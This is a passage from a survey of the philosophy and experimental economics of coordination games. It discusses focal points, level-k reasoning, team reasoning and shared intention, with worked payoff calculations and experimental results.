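Suppose A learns that B expects him at Wendy's this time. B will go to Wendy's to meet him, so A should go there too, however often they have been to McDonald's. Schönherr thinks their past visits stop mattering even if A learns that B expects him at McDonald's. A then knows from B's expectation that B will go to McDonald's, and he should go there because B will. Schönherr compares this to learning that a red light is shining on a chair that looks red, after which its looking red is no longer a reason to think that it is red. In the same way, once A has a belief about what B expects, their past visits are no longer part of his evidence.

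If this is right, Lewis's reasoning undermines itself. A knows that B predicts A's behaviour from the record, so A is not entitled to use the record to predict B's. The same holds for B, so neither has any grounds left for expecting the other to act in a particular way.

Schönherr's solution is to have the friends reason in stages. At first, neither has a view about what the other expects. While they suspend judgment on this, each may use the record to predict that the other will go to McDonald's. They may consider each other's reasoning only afterwards.

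Lewis probably does not need this remedy. The Wendy's example is convincing because B's expectation comes from somewhere other than the record, whereas in Lewis's account, A's belief about what B expects comes from the record itself. Someone who trusts a friend about a train time because she knows the friend read it off the timetable is still relying on the timetable. Schönherr considers a similar objection and replies that only the expectation matters, wherever it came from. That may be true of how A should use the expectation once he has it, but A still needs the record as a reason for having it.

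Suspending judgment would not help Sally much in any case. It would let her treat red's prominence as evidence of what Joe will do, if it is evidence, which Gilbert disputes. Sally has no record of Joe pressing red buttons.

Schönherr makes a stronger objection to Gilbert's own account of impulse. If A feels drawn to McDonald's but learns that B is going to Wendy's, he should go to Wendy's. If A no longer feels drawn to McDonald's but knows that B still does and will act on it, he should go to McDonald's. In both cases A should act on what he believes about B, regardless of his own impulse. For a rational agent, then, Gilbert's explanation reduces to predicting the other person's behaviour.

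### Solving a joint puzzle

All of these arguments assume that Sally is looking for a best reply to Joe's choice. Schelling often described his players differently, as people trying to find the key to a puzzle. In *Finding the key*, Sugden and Zamarron Hernandez (2006) argue that his account contains a sound theory of how rational players solve coordination problems, although it is not the kind of deductive system that classical game theory presupposes.

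Colombo and Guala (2021), in *Rational Coordination Without Beliefs*, develop this idea into an argument about Hi-Lo. Ann and Bob are driving home from work, and one of them has to collect the children from the nursery while the other buys dinner. They have made no plan, and Ann has left her phone at the office. Ann works nearer the superstore and Bob nearer the nursery, so the best arrangement is for Ann to shop and Bob to collect the children. The opposite arrangement would also get both jobs done, but less conveniently. Colombo and Guala propose that each of them reason as follows:

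1. My goal is to maximise my payoff, and yours is to maximise yours.
2. The best way for us to achieve both goals is for Ann to shop and Bob to collect the children.
3. So Ann will shop and Bob will collect the children.

Colombo and Guala call this *belief-less reasoning*, because none of its premises is about what either person expects. Ann can work out afterwards what to expect of Bob. A standard game theorist would object that shopping is best for Ann only if Bob goes to the nursery. Colombo and Guala answer with a Principle of Relevant Information, which requires a decision-maker to consider all and only the information relevant to her problem. Ann and Bob can't decide what to do by reasoning about each other's beliefs, so they should ignore those beliefs and go by their ranking of the outcomes. Colombo and Guala maintain that this is consistent with common knowledge of rationality,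 since each can expect the other to do the same.

This argument overlooks that Bob's beliefs can matter to Ann even if she cannot work out what they are. If she saw Bob's car outside the superstore, she ought to drive to the nursery, so his choice mattered to her all along. Colombo and Guala could say that their reasoning applies only when she has no such evidence. But she would then be relying on Bob to do his part without any evidence that he will, and Hodgson's puzzle calls that step into question. They reply that one cannot reject the step by appealing to the standard conception of rationality, because the adequacy of that conception is what is in dispute.

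Even if the argument succeeds for Ann and Bob, it does not apply to Sally and Joe. Colombo and Guala restrict it to games in which one equilibrium is better for everybody than every other outcome, and in Sally and Joe's game no colour is better than the others. Comparing *methods* of choosing would repeat Gauthier's redescription. If both press whatever stands out, they are certain to escape, whereas if both press at random, they have one chance in four. But pressing blue would also work if both did it.

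Schelling's answer to the rival method is that a key must be one that both players recognise. Sally has no reason to think Joe will hit on blue, while the broadcast has drawn his attention to red. This answer depends on how people like Joe respond to what catches their attention, and Schelling was willing to use such facts. Sugden reads him as giving practical advice that must pass two tests. Following it must be in each player's interest given what the other will probably do, and it must also be in her interest if the other follows it. For an ordinary Sally and Joe, "press red" passes both tests, while "press blue" passes only the second.

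Gilbert would not count the advice as a requirement of rationality, because it depends on human psychology. She points out that we might one day meet rational beings who lack that psychology. If one of them were in the other cell, Sally would have no reason to press red until she had some idea how such beings respond to things that stand out.

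## How people find focal points in experiments

Under Gilbert's argument, Sally may press red if she has grounds to predict that Joe will, so it matters what people in their position do. Experiments have tested how often people match and how they manage it. Two people may match because they share a taste, because they guessed each other's tastes correctly, or because they found the same rule for choosing.

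### Three kinds of salience

Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, distinguished three kinds of salience. An option has *primary salience* for a player if it comes to her mind or appeals to her. It has *secondary salience* if she expects it to come to the other player's mind, which makes it her best reply to someone who picks whatever comes to mind. It has *Schelling salience* if it follows from a rule that would lead both players to the same option if both used it. For example, a woman who has to name a date may first think of her own birthday. If she has to guess which date a stranger named, she might say Christmas Day. If she and the stranger win a prize for naming the same date, she might look for a rule and choose 1 January, because it is the first day of the year.

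To tell these apart, experimenters ask different people the same question but give them different tasks. One group picks an answer with nothing to gain from matching, while another tries to match. A further task, guessing what somebody else picked, measures secondary salience. The lecture slides *Coordination* (Wang, 2025) describe how to interpret the results. If the answers are much the same in all three tasks, shared tastes and guesses about them are enough to explain any matching. If picks and guesses agree but the people trying to match answer differently, they are probably using Schelling salience.

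Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024), in *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*, used this method with business students at the University of California, San Diego. Each student got three cards, two naming American presidents and one naming a Chinese city, and shuffled them so that nobody could use the cards' order as a clue. Students in the matching task won $5 if they chose the same card as an anonymous partner. The experimenters added a fourth task, in which students won $5 if they and a partner both chose the card that an earlier participant had judged different from the others. The table gives the percentage who chose the city.

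| Cards | Picking | Guessing a pick | Trying to match | Looking for the different one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buchanan, Pierce, Tianjin | 48 | 46 | 64 | 87 |
| Buchanan, Pierce, Shanghai | 71 | 76 | 74 | 94 |
| Lincoln, Washington, Shanghai | 40 | 51 | 38 | 92 |
| Lincoln, Washington, Tianjin | 27 | 16 | 22 | 80 |

The experimenters measured coordination by the chance that two participants, drawn at random, had chosen the same card. If m of n participants choose a particular card, the chance that both people drawn chose it is m(m − 1) / n(n − 1), and the sum over the three cards is the chance of a match. In the first row, 75 people tried to match, and about 48, 16 and 11 of them chose the respective cards. The chance of a match is therefore (48 × 47 + 16 × 15 + 11 × 10) / (75 × 74), or 47 per cent. Gneezy and Rottenstreich divide this by the one-in-three chance of matching somebody who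 chooses at random, which gives an index of 1.41. An index of 1 means that the group did no better than chance.

Buchanan and Pierce are obscure presidents and Tianjin is not among the most famous Chinese cities, so fame doesn't single out any of the three cards. About half of the students picked Tianjin or guessed that somebody else had, but nearly two-thirds chose it when they had to match a partner's choice. Some apparently noticed that it was the only city and expected their partners to notice too. The second row doesn't separate the kinds of salience, because Shanghai is both the most famous card and the only city.

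With Lincoln, Washington and Shanghai, students matched no more often than chance, with an index of 0.98. When asked which option was different, 92 per cent chose Shanghai, but only 38 per cent chose it when they had to match. Gneezy and Rottenstreich conclude that famous options draw people into asking which one others will think of, even when that question has no clear answer. The last row shows the same problem with Tianjin, a less famous city. Everybody would have won if everybody had chosen Tianjin, but a single student who saw this would have done better to choose Washington, because she would have matched 40 per cent of the others instead of 22 per cent.

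These students also shared a lot of knowledge. They could tell a famous president from an obscure one, and someone who didn't recognize Tianjin as a city would have had little basis for choosing. Populations may also differ in what they look for. Gneezy and Rottenstreich cite a study by Bardsley and colleagues (2010), in which Dutch participants tended to use distinctiveness and English participants used prominence.

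### How a slight bias can end the regress

Level-k reasoning turns the idea of secondary salience into a general model. A *level-0* player chooses without thinking about the other player. A *level-1* player believes the other is at level 0 and makes the best reply to that player's choice. A *level-2* player makes the best reply to a level-1 player, and so on.

Suppose two people win a prize if they both say "heads" or both say "tails". If level-0 players are equally likely to say either, a level-1 player has no reason to prefer one, and higher levels do no better. But suppose that 55 per cent of level-0 players say "heads", perhaps because people usually mention it first. Then:

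1. A level-1 player wins with probability 0.55 by saying "heads" and 0.45 by saying "tails", so she says "heads".
2. A level-2 player expects a level-1 player, who is certain to say "heads", so he says "heads" too.
3. Every higher level says "heads" for the same reason.

A bias of 51 per cent would have the same effect, because the first step turns any lead into a definite choice. The regress ends because the player at the bottom has no expectations to justify. Sally's calculation, in which one person in ten pressed red because it stood out, was the first step of this reasoning.

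This solution depends entirely on what the players assume about level 0. If level-0 players leaned towards tails, the same steps would lead everybody to say "tails". If A believes that unreflective people say "heads" and B believes they say "tails", A will say "heads" and B "tails" at every level. Each will be sure of winning, and thinking harder will not reveal the mistake. Alaoui, Janezic and Penta (2022), in *Coordination and Sophistication*, note that reasoning which starts from an equilibrium stays there, so it adds nothing to the first impulse.

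The assumption is also hard to check. In Vincent Crawford, Uri Gneezy and Yuval Rottenstreich's version of the model, level-0 players exist only in the minds of level-1 players, so an experimenter cannot observe how a level-0 player behaves. The model may predict well, but it doesn't show that rationality requires anyone to say "heads".

### When each player prefers a different match

In all of these games, the players don't care which option they match on. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich tested whether a salient label still helps when players do care. In one game, described in the web appendix to their paper *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (2008), each player imagines that they and a University of Chicago student must each go to either the Sears Tower or the less famous AT&T Building across the street. In the version with equal payoffs, each receives $100 if they meet at either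 building. In the other version, meeting at the Sears Tower pays player 1 $100 and player 2 $110, while meeting at the AT&T Building pays player 1 $110 and player 2 $100. Both still want to meet, but they disagree about where. Game theorists call this a *Battle of the Sexes* game.

The skyscraper game was hypothetical, but Crawford and colleagues also ran games for real money in which two players were paid if they chose the same letter, X or Y, where X was the salient label. In the version with equal payoffs, matching on either letter earned each player $5. In the version with the smallest conflict of interest, player 1 earned $5 for matching on X and $5.10 for matching on Y, while player 2 earned $5.10 on X and $5 on Y. Other versions raised the larger payoff to $6 or $10.

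Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) report in *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining* that players in the most extreme cases matched less often than they would have by tossing coins. Yet a difference of ten cents should hardly matter to players who get nothing if they fail to match. Player 1 should choose X if she thinks player 2 is more than about 50.5 per cent likely to do so.

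Level-k reasoning offers an explanation for why such a small difference had so large an effect, which selfishness alone does not explain. Crawford and colleagues assumed that level-0 players lean towards the option that pays them more, and that labels affect them only when the payoffs are equal. A level-1 player 1 therefore expects player 2 to choose X, and gives way by choosing X. A level-1 player 2 expects player 1 to choose Y, and gives way by choosing Y. These two players fail to match because each gives way to the other. Two level-2 players also fail to match, because each expects the other to give way and so chooses their own better-paying option. A level-1 and a level-2 player do match. If 70 per cent of players are at level 1 and 30 per cent at level 2, two players drawn at random will match with a probability of 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42 per cent.

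In *Coordination games with asymmetric payoffs*, Van Elten and Penczynski (2019) repeated these games and collected the players' reasons. Their 142 students in Mannheim and Heidelberg played in teams of two against other teams. Before making a final decision, each student sent her team-mate a suggested choice with an explanation. The computer then picked one of the two final decisions at random to count for the team, so each student had a reason to persuade her team-mate by explaining her choice well. Three research assistants classified the messages.

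In the X and Y games, the students often matched when the payoffs were equal and often failed to when they were unequal, at rates similar to those in the original experiment. In their messages, students with equal payoffs tended to start from the labels, and many asked what both sides together ought to do. With unequal payoffs, most started from the payoffs and assumed that an unreflective opponent would take the option that paid him more. One student proposed taking the worse option because the other side would probably "take their best answer". Another, playing for a difference of four cents, expected the other side to give in, so she chose the option that paid her own team more. A third wrote, "It depends on how far we think," and saw no way to settle the matter.

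Because the same students played both kinds of game, differences between groups of people can't explain the change in reasoning. The students wrote their messages to persuade a team-mate and may have left out part of what they thought, but the messages support the assumption about level 0 better than the choices alone could.

Level-k reasoning does not explain everything people do when their interests conflict. Isoni and colleagues describe two games by Marco Faillo and co-workers in which players had to match on one of three unlabelled options. In both games, one option paid the players 10 and 9 and another paid them 9 and 10. When the third option paid 9 and 9, 69 per cent of players chose it, although level-k theory predicts that no player above level 0 would. Its equal payoffs seem to have made it focal. When the third option paid 9 and 8, only 5.6 per cent chose it, although it was still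 the odd one out.

Alaoui and colleagues found that people can sometimes coordinate in a Battle of the Sexes game by using beliefs about who thinks further ahead. They gave students a test of strategic sophistication, labelled the highest and lowest scorers, and had them play both with people who shared their label and with people who had the other one. Players matched more often when their labels differed, and the extra matches were on the option the low scorer preferred. The explanation is that the low scorer follows his own reasoning to the option he likes best, while the high scorer expects this and gives way. Coordinating this way doesn't require a focal point, but the players must agree on which of them is less sophisticated.

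### Bargaining with hidden payoffs

People outside the laboratory seldom know exactly what an agreement is worth to the other side. Isoni and colleagues suspected that experiments had made conflicts of interest unusually obvious, and that focal points might work better if players knew less about the payoffs. They recruited 118 students at the University of East Anglia and asked each to make thirty decisions, with no feedback in between.

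In each decision, a player saw a table with herself at one end, her partner at the other and two discs between them. The players separately claimed discs, and each earned the value of what she had claimed unless both claimed the same disc, in which case neither earned anything. In half the decisions, each player had a different disc nearer to her, which suggested that each should take the nearer one. In the other half, both discs were equally far from both players. Isoni and colleagues matched every participant with every other participant whose view of the table was compatible and calculated how often the pairs would have succeeded.

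| What the players knew | Disc values | Success when each had a nearer disc | Success when neither did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both discs worth the same | £10, £10 | 80% | 48% |
| All values; both wanted the same disc | £10, £11 | 58% | 47% |
| All values; both wanted the same disc | £5, £16 | 52% | 47% |
| Only their own values | £10, £11 | 52% | 48% |
| Only their own values | £5, £16 | 51% | 47% |
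| Neither player's values | £10, £11 | 64% | 50% |
| Neither player's values | £5, £16 | 62% | 46% |

Nearness was a powerful cue when both discs were worth £10, but it helped much less when both players wanted the same disc. When the discs differed in value by only £1, players were again oddly accommodating. If the nearer disc was worth less, 77 per cent claimed just that disc, but if it was worth more, 62 per cent did. Some players who were nearer the more valuable disc apparently left it for a partner who was leaving it for them.

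Hiding the other player's payoffs did not help. Suppose a player knows that one disc is worth £5 to her and the other £16, but not which is worth more to her partner. If both players always take the nearer disc, they never clash, and each can expect £10.50. If each goes for the disc she values more, they clash half the time, and each can expect £8. Players would therefore do better to ignore their own payoffs. But 82 per cent of those who claimed a single disc claimed the one worth £16 to them, and players could expect only £6.96. A player who believes that her partner will choose by value does best to do the same, so people who failed to use the nearer-disc rule were not necessarily wrong about what their partners would do.

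When neither player knew which disc was worth more to whom, their only cue was nearness, as it was when both discs were worth £10. Isoni and colleagues had predicted that players would do equally well in the two cases, but the success rate was only 64 or 62 per cent when the values were unknown, compared with 80 per cent when both discs were worth £10. The players knew that their interests might conflict, and this may have weakened the cue, even though they could do nothing about the conflict.

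A salient cue can also make coordination harder when the players' interests coincide. In some decisions, both players earned £11 if they both took the disc farther from them and £10 if they both took the nearer one. This is a Hi-Lo game in which the cue, closeness, points to the worse equilibrium. The success rate was 56 per cent, compared with 66 per cent when the discs were equally far from both players. Some players followed the payoffs and others followed the cue. When the better equilibrium was worth £16 and the worse one £5, the cue did no clear harm, with success rates of 73 and 77 per cent.

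## Reasoning as a team

In *team reasoning*, a player asks the football coach's question, "What should we do?", instead of A's question, "What should I do, given what I expect B to do?" She finds the combination of actions that is best for the players together and does her part in it. Sugden counts Hodgson among the founders of this approach. In Van Elten and Penczynski's experiment, many of the students wrote messages asking much the same question as the coach when the payoffs were equal.

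### From the best combination to one's own part

Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Theories of Team Agency*, write the reasoning out as premises and a conclusion. Applied to Hi-Lo, it goes like this:

1. I am one of the two players.
2. It is common knowledge between us that each of us *identifies* with the pair, which means thinking of it as a single agent with a single objective.
3. It is common knowledge that each of us wants the pair to do as well as possible.
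4. It is common knowledge that the pair does best if both of us choose high.
5. So I should choose high.

A player checks the fourth premise by comparing what the pair would get from each combination of choices. She does not have to estimate how likely her partner is to choose high, and her conclusion does not include the condition "if he will". She can then predict his choice, because the same premises lead him to choose high too.

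Gold and Sugden defend the argument by pointing out that individual reasoning has the same form. If the group has only one member, the five steps reduce to "I want the best result, this action gives it, so I should do it". Someone who accepts the argument for one agent needs a reason to reject it for two. The two versions seem to conflict in the prisoner's dilemma, where I should defect according to the individual version, but we should not both defect according to the group version. Gold and Sugden reply that the versions start from incompatible premises about whether the agent is "I" or "we", and that nobody can reason from both at once.

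The economist Ken Binmore calls any argument for cooperating in a one-off prisoner's dilemma "a wrong analysis of the wrong game". In his view, a player who wants to cooperate must have different payoffs from those in the dilemma, as Alan does if he would feel bad enough about letting Fiona down. Gold and Sugden accept that defecting is the only rational choice for a player who sees the game as a problem for herself. But they take the payoffs to record what each player wants *as an individual*, and a player who sees the game as a problem for the pair may be pursuing something else.

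Reasoning as a team differs from ordinary unselfishness, as the footballers show. They already want the same thing, so caring more about each other would not help them. Gold and Sugden make the same point with a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 8 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other gets 0, an average of 5. If each player wants to maximise the average payoff but still decides separately, cooperating is her best reply only if she thinks the other is more than 1/4 likely to cooperate, and both defecting is still an equilibrium. The players now face a game like Hi-Lo, which they still have to solve.

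### How descriptions decide which combination is best

The fourth premise requires one combination to be better than all the others, and a pure coordination game doesn't seem to have one. Bacharach dealt with this by including in the game how players describe, or *frame*, their choices to themselves. A frame is the set of concepts a player uses to think about her situation. She can compare only the combinations those concepts let her describe.

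If two people are trying to meet on Schelling's map of three houses and one crossroads, and cannot tell the houses apart, they can each go to a house, which works one time in three, or both go to the crossroads, which always works. If one goes to a house and the other to the crossroads, they miss each other. Described this way, the game is a Hi-Lo game with payoffs of 1 and 1/3, and team reasoning leads both people to choose the crossroads. If neither had noticed the crossroads, each going to a house would have been the best combination available. Sugden credits Gauthier with first seeing this link between coordination games and Hi-Lo, and lists himself and Bacharach among those who later used it to explain focal points.

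Gilbert had objected to Gauthier that Sally has no reason to redescribe her buttons in a helpful way unless Joe will do the same. In Bacharach's theory, a frame either comes to mind or doesn't, so Sally doesn't choose her description. But the players still need matching frames. If only one of them thinks of the crossroads, they will end up in different places. Sally also thinks of all four colours by name, so "we both press blue" is as certain to succeed as "we both press red". Team reasoning picks red only if she and Joe think of the buttons as "the colour on the radio" and "the rest".

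Bacharach treated the idea of "we" as part of a frame too. He thought that a Hi-Lo game normally brings it to mind, since both players can see that they would gain by choosing high together. The prisoner's dilemma does so less reliably. A player may notice that both would gain by cooperating, or she may focus on the possibility that her partner could double-cross her. Bacharach compared this to the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit. Gold and Sugden report that between 40 and 50 per cent of people typically cooperate in experiments where they play once for money with an anonymous partner. This is roughly what one would expect if people differ in how they see the game, but a mixture of generous and selfish players would produce a similar split.

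### If the other player may not be on the team

Common knowledge that both players identify with the pair is a strong assumption when they are strangers. Without it, the original problem recurs in the choice of how to reason. A will reason as a member of the team if B will, and B will if A will. Both conditions hold if both players reason as a team, but also if neither does.

Regan's *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980) addresses this problem in moral philosophy. Regan wanted a theory that would be good for each individual to follow, whatever the others did, and also good for everyone to follow together. He called this property *adaptability*. According to the blog post *Co-operative Utilitarianism* (2010), a theory is adaptable if the people who satisfy it, however many there are, are sure to produce the best results they can as a group, given what everyone else does.

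The footballers show how older theories fall short. If B always runs left, a rule-utilitarian A still passes right, because going right would be best if both players did it, and the team has no chance of scoring. An act-utilitarian A does better by passing left. But two act-utilitarians may both go left and settle for the poorer chance of a goal, as in Hodgson's puzzle. Regan proved that no traditional theory, meaning one that tells agents only which outward actions to perform, is adaptable.

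Regan's own rule is to cooperate with whoever else is cooperating. An agent first identifies the others who are willing and able to cooperate in producing the best results. She then does her part in the best plan for that group, given how everyone outside it behaves. If B always runs left, the group is just A, who passes left. If B is also a cooperator, the group includes both players, so A passes right and B runs right.

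Cooperators are hard to identify. B is a cooperator partly because he is ready to join with other cooperators, so A cannot tell what B will do without knowing whether B has recognised A as a cooperator. The economist Roy Harrod had suggested a similar idea before Regan, which the philosopher Jonathan Harrison dismissed as either circular or self-contradictory. Regan rejects both charges and spends two difficult chapters arguing that agents can follow the rule without contradiction.

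A footballer needs more than that. Suppose each of two players wrongly believes the other always goes left. Each then goes left himself, as the best plan for a group of one, and sees the other do what he predicted. They have failed to follow Regan's rule, because neither recognised that the other was willing to cooperate, but they can't tell from the result that they made a mistake. Regan judges a theory by what happens when agents actually do what it requires, and says his main concern is with theory rather than practice.

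### Putting a probability on the other player

Bacharach used a probability instead of requiring players to identify cooperators. Each player has a probability w of seeing the game as a problem for "us", independently of the other player. He supposed that a player who sees the game this way also gets a sense of how likely others are to do so. That player then looks for the best plan for whichever players turn out to be team reasoners, allowing for what the rest will do. Bacharach called this *circumspect* team reasoning.

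With two players, both follow the plan with probability w², exactly one does with probability 2w(1 − w), and neither does with probability (1 − w)². Suppose the team wants the average payoff to be as high as possible. If the averages in these three cases are C, F and D, the plan is worth

w²C + 2w(1 − w)F + (1 − w)²D.

The alternative is for team reasoners to do the same as everybody else, which is worth D.

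Suppose that in the stag hunt, each player reasons as a team with probability w, and players who don't will hunt hare. Two stag hunters average 4 and two hare hunters average 3. If one hunts stag and the other hare, they get 0 and 3, an average of 1.5. The team's plan to hunt stag is therefore worth 4w² + 3w(1 − w) + 3(1 − w)², which simplifies to 4w² − 3w + 3. This is more than the 3 they would average by both hunting hare only if w is above 3/4.

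An individual who chooses her best reply needs the same confidence before she hunts stag. The thresholds agree because a hare hunter gets 3 whatever the other player does, so the plan changes the payoffs only of the people who follow it. Each of them gets 4 with probability w and otherwise nothing. If w is 0.7, the plan is worth 2.86 per player on average, less than the 3 from hunting hare, so the team should hunt hare even if both players happen to be team reasoners.

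The agreement depends on assessing the plan, as the formula does, before anyone knows who will reason as a team. A hunter who counts herself as certain to follow the plan expects the pair's average payoff to be 4 with probability w and 1.5 otherwise, which is better than 3 if w is above 0.6. She needs less confidence because she also counts the benefit to a partner who hunts stag with her, though 0.6 is still a lot of confidence to have in a stranger.

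In Fiona and Alan's prisoner's dilemma, the players' average payoff is 3 if both cooperate, 2 if only one does and 1 if neither does. Suppose each player independently reasons as a team with probability w and otherwise defects. A plan for both to cooperate then has an expected average payoff of 3w² + 4w(1 − w) + (1 − w)², which simplifies to 1 + 2w. A plan for only one particular player to cooperate gives 1 + w, and a plan for both to defect gives 1. The plan for both to cooperate is therefore best whenever w is above zero.

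The same formula gives a threshold for Hi-Lo and for Gold and Sugden's prisoner's dilemma:

| Game | What the others do | Average if both follow the plan | Average if one does | Average if neither does | Plan is better if w is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-Lo | choose low | 2 | 0 | 1 | above 2/3 |
| Stag hunt | hunt hare | 4 | 1.5 | 3 | above 3/4 |
| Prisoner's dilemma (3, 1, 0, 4) | defect | 3 | 2 | 1 | above 0 |
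| Gold and Sugden's prisoner's dilemma | defect | 8 | 5 | 6 | above 1/2 |

The figure for Hi-Lo rests on the pessimistic assumption that everyone outside the team chooses low, when in fact few people do. If the others choose at random, planning high is better than planning low at every value of w. But the assumption shows how much the original argument depended on the second premise. If everyone outside the team does choose low, a team reasoner who is only half sure that her partner is also team reasoning should choose low too.

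The prisoner's dilemma has the opposite problem. If w is 0.01, Fiona should help Alan with his harvest even though she is 99 per cent sure that he won't help her. She would probably get 0 and he would get 4, but their average of 2 is better than the 1 they would each get if she stayed at home. Gold and Sugden note that Bacharach's theory implies this whenever one-sided cooperation is better for the pair than mutual defection. Regan's rule does too, if the best consequences are those with the highest average payoff.

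### Joining only with assurance

Sugden instead makes a team member's obligation conditional on the others. In his version, a player who identifies with a group is ready to do her part in pursuing its objective, but only if she has reason to believe that the others identify with the group and reason in this same way, that they have reason to believe this of one another, and so on.

Team reasoning refers to itself, since one of its premises is that the others use it. Gold and Sugden argue that this is no more circular than an international treaty that comes into force once a certain number of countries have ratified it. A country that ratifies is bound at once but doesn't have to act until enough others have ratified.

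The comparison with treaties explains how a conditional commitment can make sense without anybody going first. But it works for treaties because somebody counts the ratifications and announces the total. Two strangers who have each privately made the commitment get no such announcement, so both will go on doing nothing. Gold and Sugden suggest that public acts of commitment or long experience could assure each person that others are committed too. For example, where strangers usually give directions when asked, people may reasonably conclude that others share the practice and the reasoning behind it.

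The two versions also tend to go with different objectives for the team. In *Team Reasoning*, Gold contrasts the average payoff, which allows one member to make a sacrifice for the others, with Sugden's later proposal that team members look for mutual advantage. Sugden compares each player's payoff with what she could guarantee herself. In the prisoner's dilemma, Fiona can guarantee herself 1 by defecting. Mutual cooperation passes his test because it gives both players 3, but helping Alan when he does nothing in return fails because it leaves her with 0.

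Gold and Sugden's *Collective Intentions and Team Agency* (2007) treats the intentions behind joint action as the ones that team reasoning produces. Roth, in *Team Reasoning and Shared Intention*, replies that a player could not rationally form such an intention without believing or presuming something about her fellow participants. If he is right, a willing player can reason as a team member without estimating what her partner will choose, but she still needs some view of her partner to form the intention.

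### Do people reason this way?

People choose high in Hi-Lo, but this is weak evidence for team reasoning, because a player who assumes that her partner will choose at random also chooses high. A better test is a game in which the rule that would work best for both players selects a different option from the one people pick without thinking. If the cards name Lincoln, Washington and Tianjin, for example, a team reasoner would choose Tianjin, the only name that isn't a president's, while someone who picks the first name that comes to mind would choose a famous president.

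*Explaining Focal Points* (Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues, 2010) uses two experiments to compare team reasoning with cognitive hierarchy theory, a close relative of level-k reasoning. One experiment strongly supported team reasoning, and the other supported cognitive hierarchy theory. The contrast that Gneezy and Rottenstreich report between the study's Dutch and English participants suggests a similar division, because the Dutch tended to choose distinctive options, which are the kind a team reasoner looks for.

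Bardsley and Ule (2017), in *Focal points revisited*, tested the simpler explanation that players treat their partner's choice as random and make the best reply to it. They devised games in which this explanation and team reasoning predict different choices, and the results did not fit the simpler explanation. Other level-k explanations remain possible, because a level-k player need not believe that unreflective people choose at random.

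If people use both kinds of reasoning, a team reasoner risks being paired with someone who uses the other kind. With the three cards, she would choose Tianjin and her partner would choose Washington, even though each had followed a sensible method. The experiments therefore support Bacharach's assumption that a partner may or may not use team reasoning, but a player can't use them to determine the value of w for a particular stranger.

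### Whether one can choose to join

Weirich suggests that identifying with a team is one kind of commitment that might start rational agents coordinating, but he doubts that it is fully rational. A team reasoner may act against her own preferences, even if they are rational and already take everything into account. Bacharach's answer was that a player who sees the game as a problem for "us" does not see herself as acting against her preferences. Weirich replies that a player can be aware of both her own point of view and the team's, and that losing sight of her preferences would not make it rational to act against them.

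This objection is more serious in the prisoner's dilemma than in Hi-Lo. In Hi-Lo, neither player prefers any other outcome to both choosing high. Choosing high goes against a player's preferences only if she thinks her partner is more than 2/3 likely to choose low, and a player with no view about her partner has no such belief.

Weirich also thinks that a change in preferences could replace team reasoning. Suppose that loyalty to the team makes choosing high worth an extra 1.5 to each player. High is then worth 3.5 or 1.5, depending on what the partner does, while low is worth 0 or 1, so each player will choose high whatever she expects her partner to do. Gold and Sugden had looked for a change of this kind in existing theories of fairness and kindness and found none. The players' payoffs in Hi-Lo are always equal, so a dislike of inequality makes no difference. Returning kindness doesn't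 help either, because if one player chooses low, the kindest thing the other can do is choose low too. A bonus for loyalty would avoid both problems, but Weirich doesn't explain why rational players would have it. He turns instead to his own proposal about intentions that other players foresee.

Those who accept team reasoning disagree about whether a player can decide to use it. According to Gold, Bacharach thought that coming to see a group as "us" is a psychological process that triggers team reasoning. His theory describes what it is rational to do only for a player who already identifies with the group. Sugden holds that a player chooses whether to endorse team reasoning, but that her goals cannot settle the choice, because every goal belongs to some agent and she has not yet decided which agent she is part of.

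The philosopher Susan Hurley disagreed with both. She held that a person can recognise that a group she belongs to could bring about results she prefers to any she could achieve alone, and can choose to act as part of it for that reason. Gold objects that it is unclear why an individual's goals should determine whether she joins once groups count as agents too. She adds that joining may not serve those goals anyway. A player in the prisoner's dilemma prefers the 3 she gets if both players cooperate to the 1 she gets if neither does, so she would like to be part of a team that cooperates. But she would prefer that her partner reasoned as a team member while she did not, because she would then get 4. Gold concludes that if joining is rational, it is probably for some reason other than that it serves a person's goals.

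Bacharach thought that people cannot choose their own frame but can influence each other's. In notes for a chapter he did not live to write, he gave the example of somebody asking, "Would you like to dance?" The question may make the other person think of something the two of them could do together, and both may then see it as a matter for "us".

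## Intentions that are conditional on each other

Someone who answers "Would you like to dance?" with "I will if you will" has a *conditional intention*, which is an intention to act if some condition holds. This is more than a wish, but she hasn't yet decided to dance. A team reasoner who thinks "we should dance, so I'll do my part" reaches an unconditional conclusion. Philosophers disagree about whether two people can decide to act together when each one's intention is conditional on the other's.

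### How two people can settle one question

Velleman imagines a dean asking what a philosophy department with seventeen members intends to do about a vacant post. No member can intend to fill the post in a particular way, because none has the power to decide that alone. The dean is asking about one intention that all seventeen share, rather than seventeen separate intentions that happen to agree.

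Velleman finds this puzzling because he thinks an intention has to settle something. He borrows the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between goals and intentions. A scholar can have the goals of winning a research fellowship and winning a visiting professorship in the same year, even if she knows that she can't hold both. But she can't intend to hold both, and strictly speaking she can't intend to hold either, because other people will decide and she can only intend what is up to her. When she forms an intention, she makes the matter turn out one way and regards it as closed. It is hard to see how two people could both do this for the same question, because if A has decided what B will do, the matter is no longer up to B.

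Suppose A and B decide to lift a heavy sofa together. If each intends that *they* will lift it, each seems to have decided for both of them. If each intends only to lift one end and hopes the other person will lift the opposite end, neither has settled whether the sofa will be lifted. Two stag hunters who each choose a best reply are in the second situation, because each decides only where he himself will go. They have a common goal, but Velleman wants to know how people could also share the decision.

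Velleman's solution develops an early account by Margaret Gilbert, who also devised the example of Sally and Joe. She described a "pool of wills" that forms when each person expresses a commitment on the understanding that nobody is committed until everyone has done the same. Velleman thought she was right but had not fully explained how several conditional commitments become a single decision.

### "Then I will"

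Velleman starts with one person, who is sitting in an armchair and would like a walk, but not quite enough to get up. He says, "I'm going out for a walk." If he stays in the chair, he will have said something false, and his wish to avoid this may be enough to get him moving. According to the philosopher John Searle, an intention represents an action as the effect of that very representation, and it does cause the action. The announcement fits this analysis because the speaker means something like "I am hereby causing myself to go for a walk", and saying so helps cause the walk. Velleman concludes that the announcement can itself be an intention. This matters for his argument because two people can make one statement together, as when a husband finishes his wife's anecdote.

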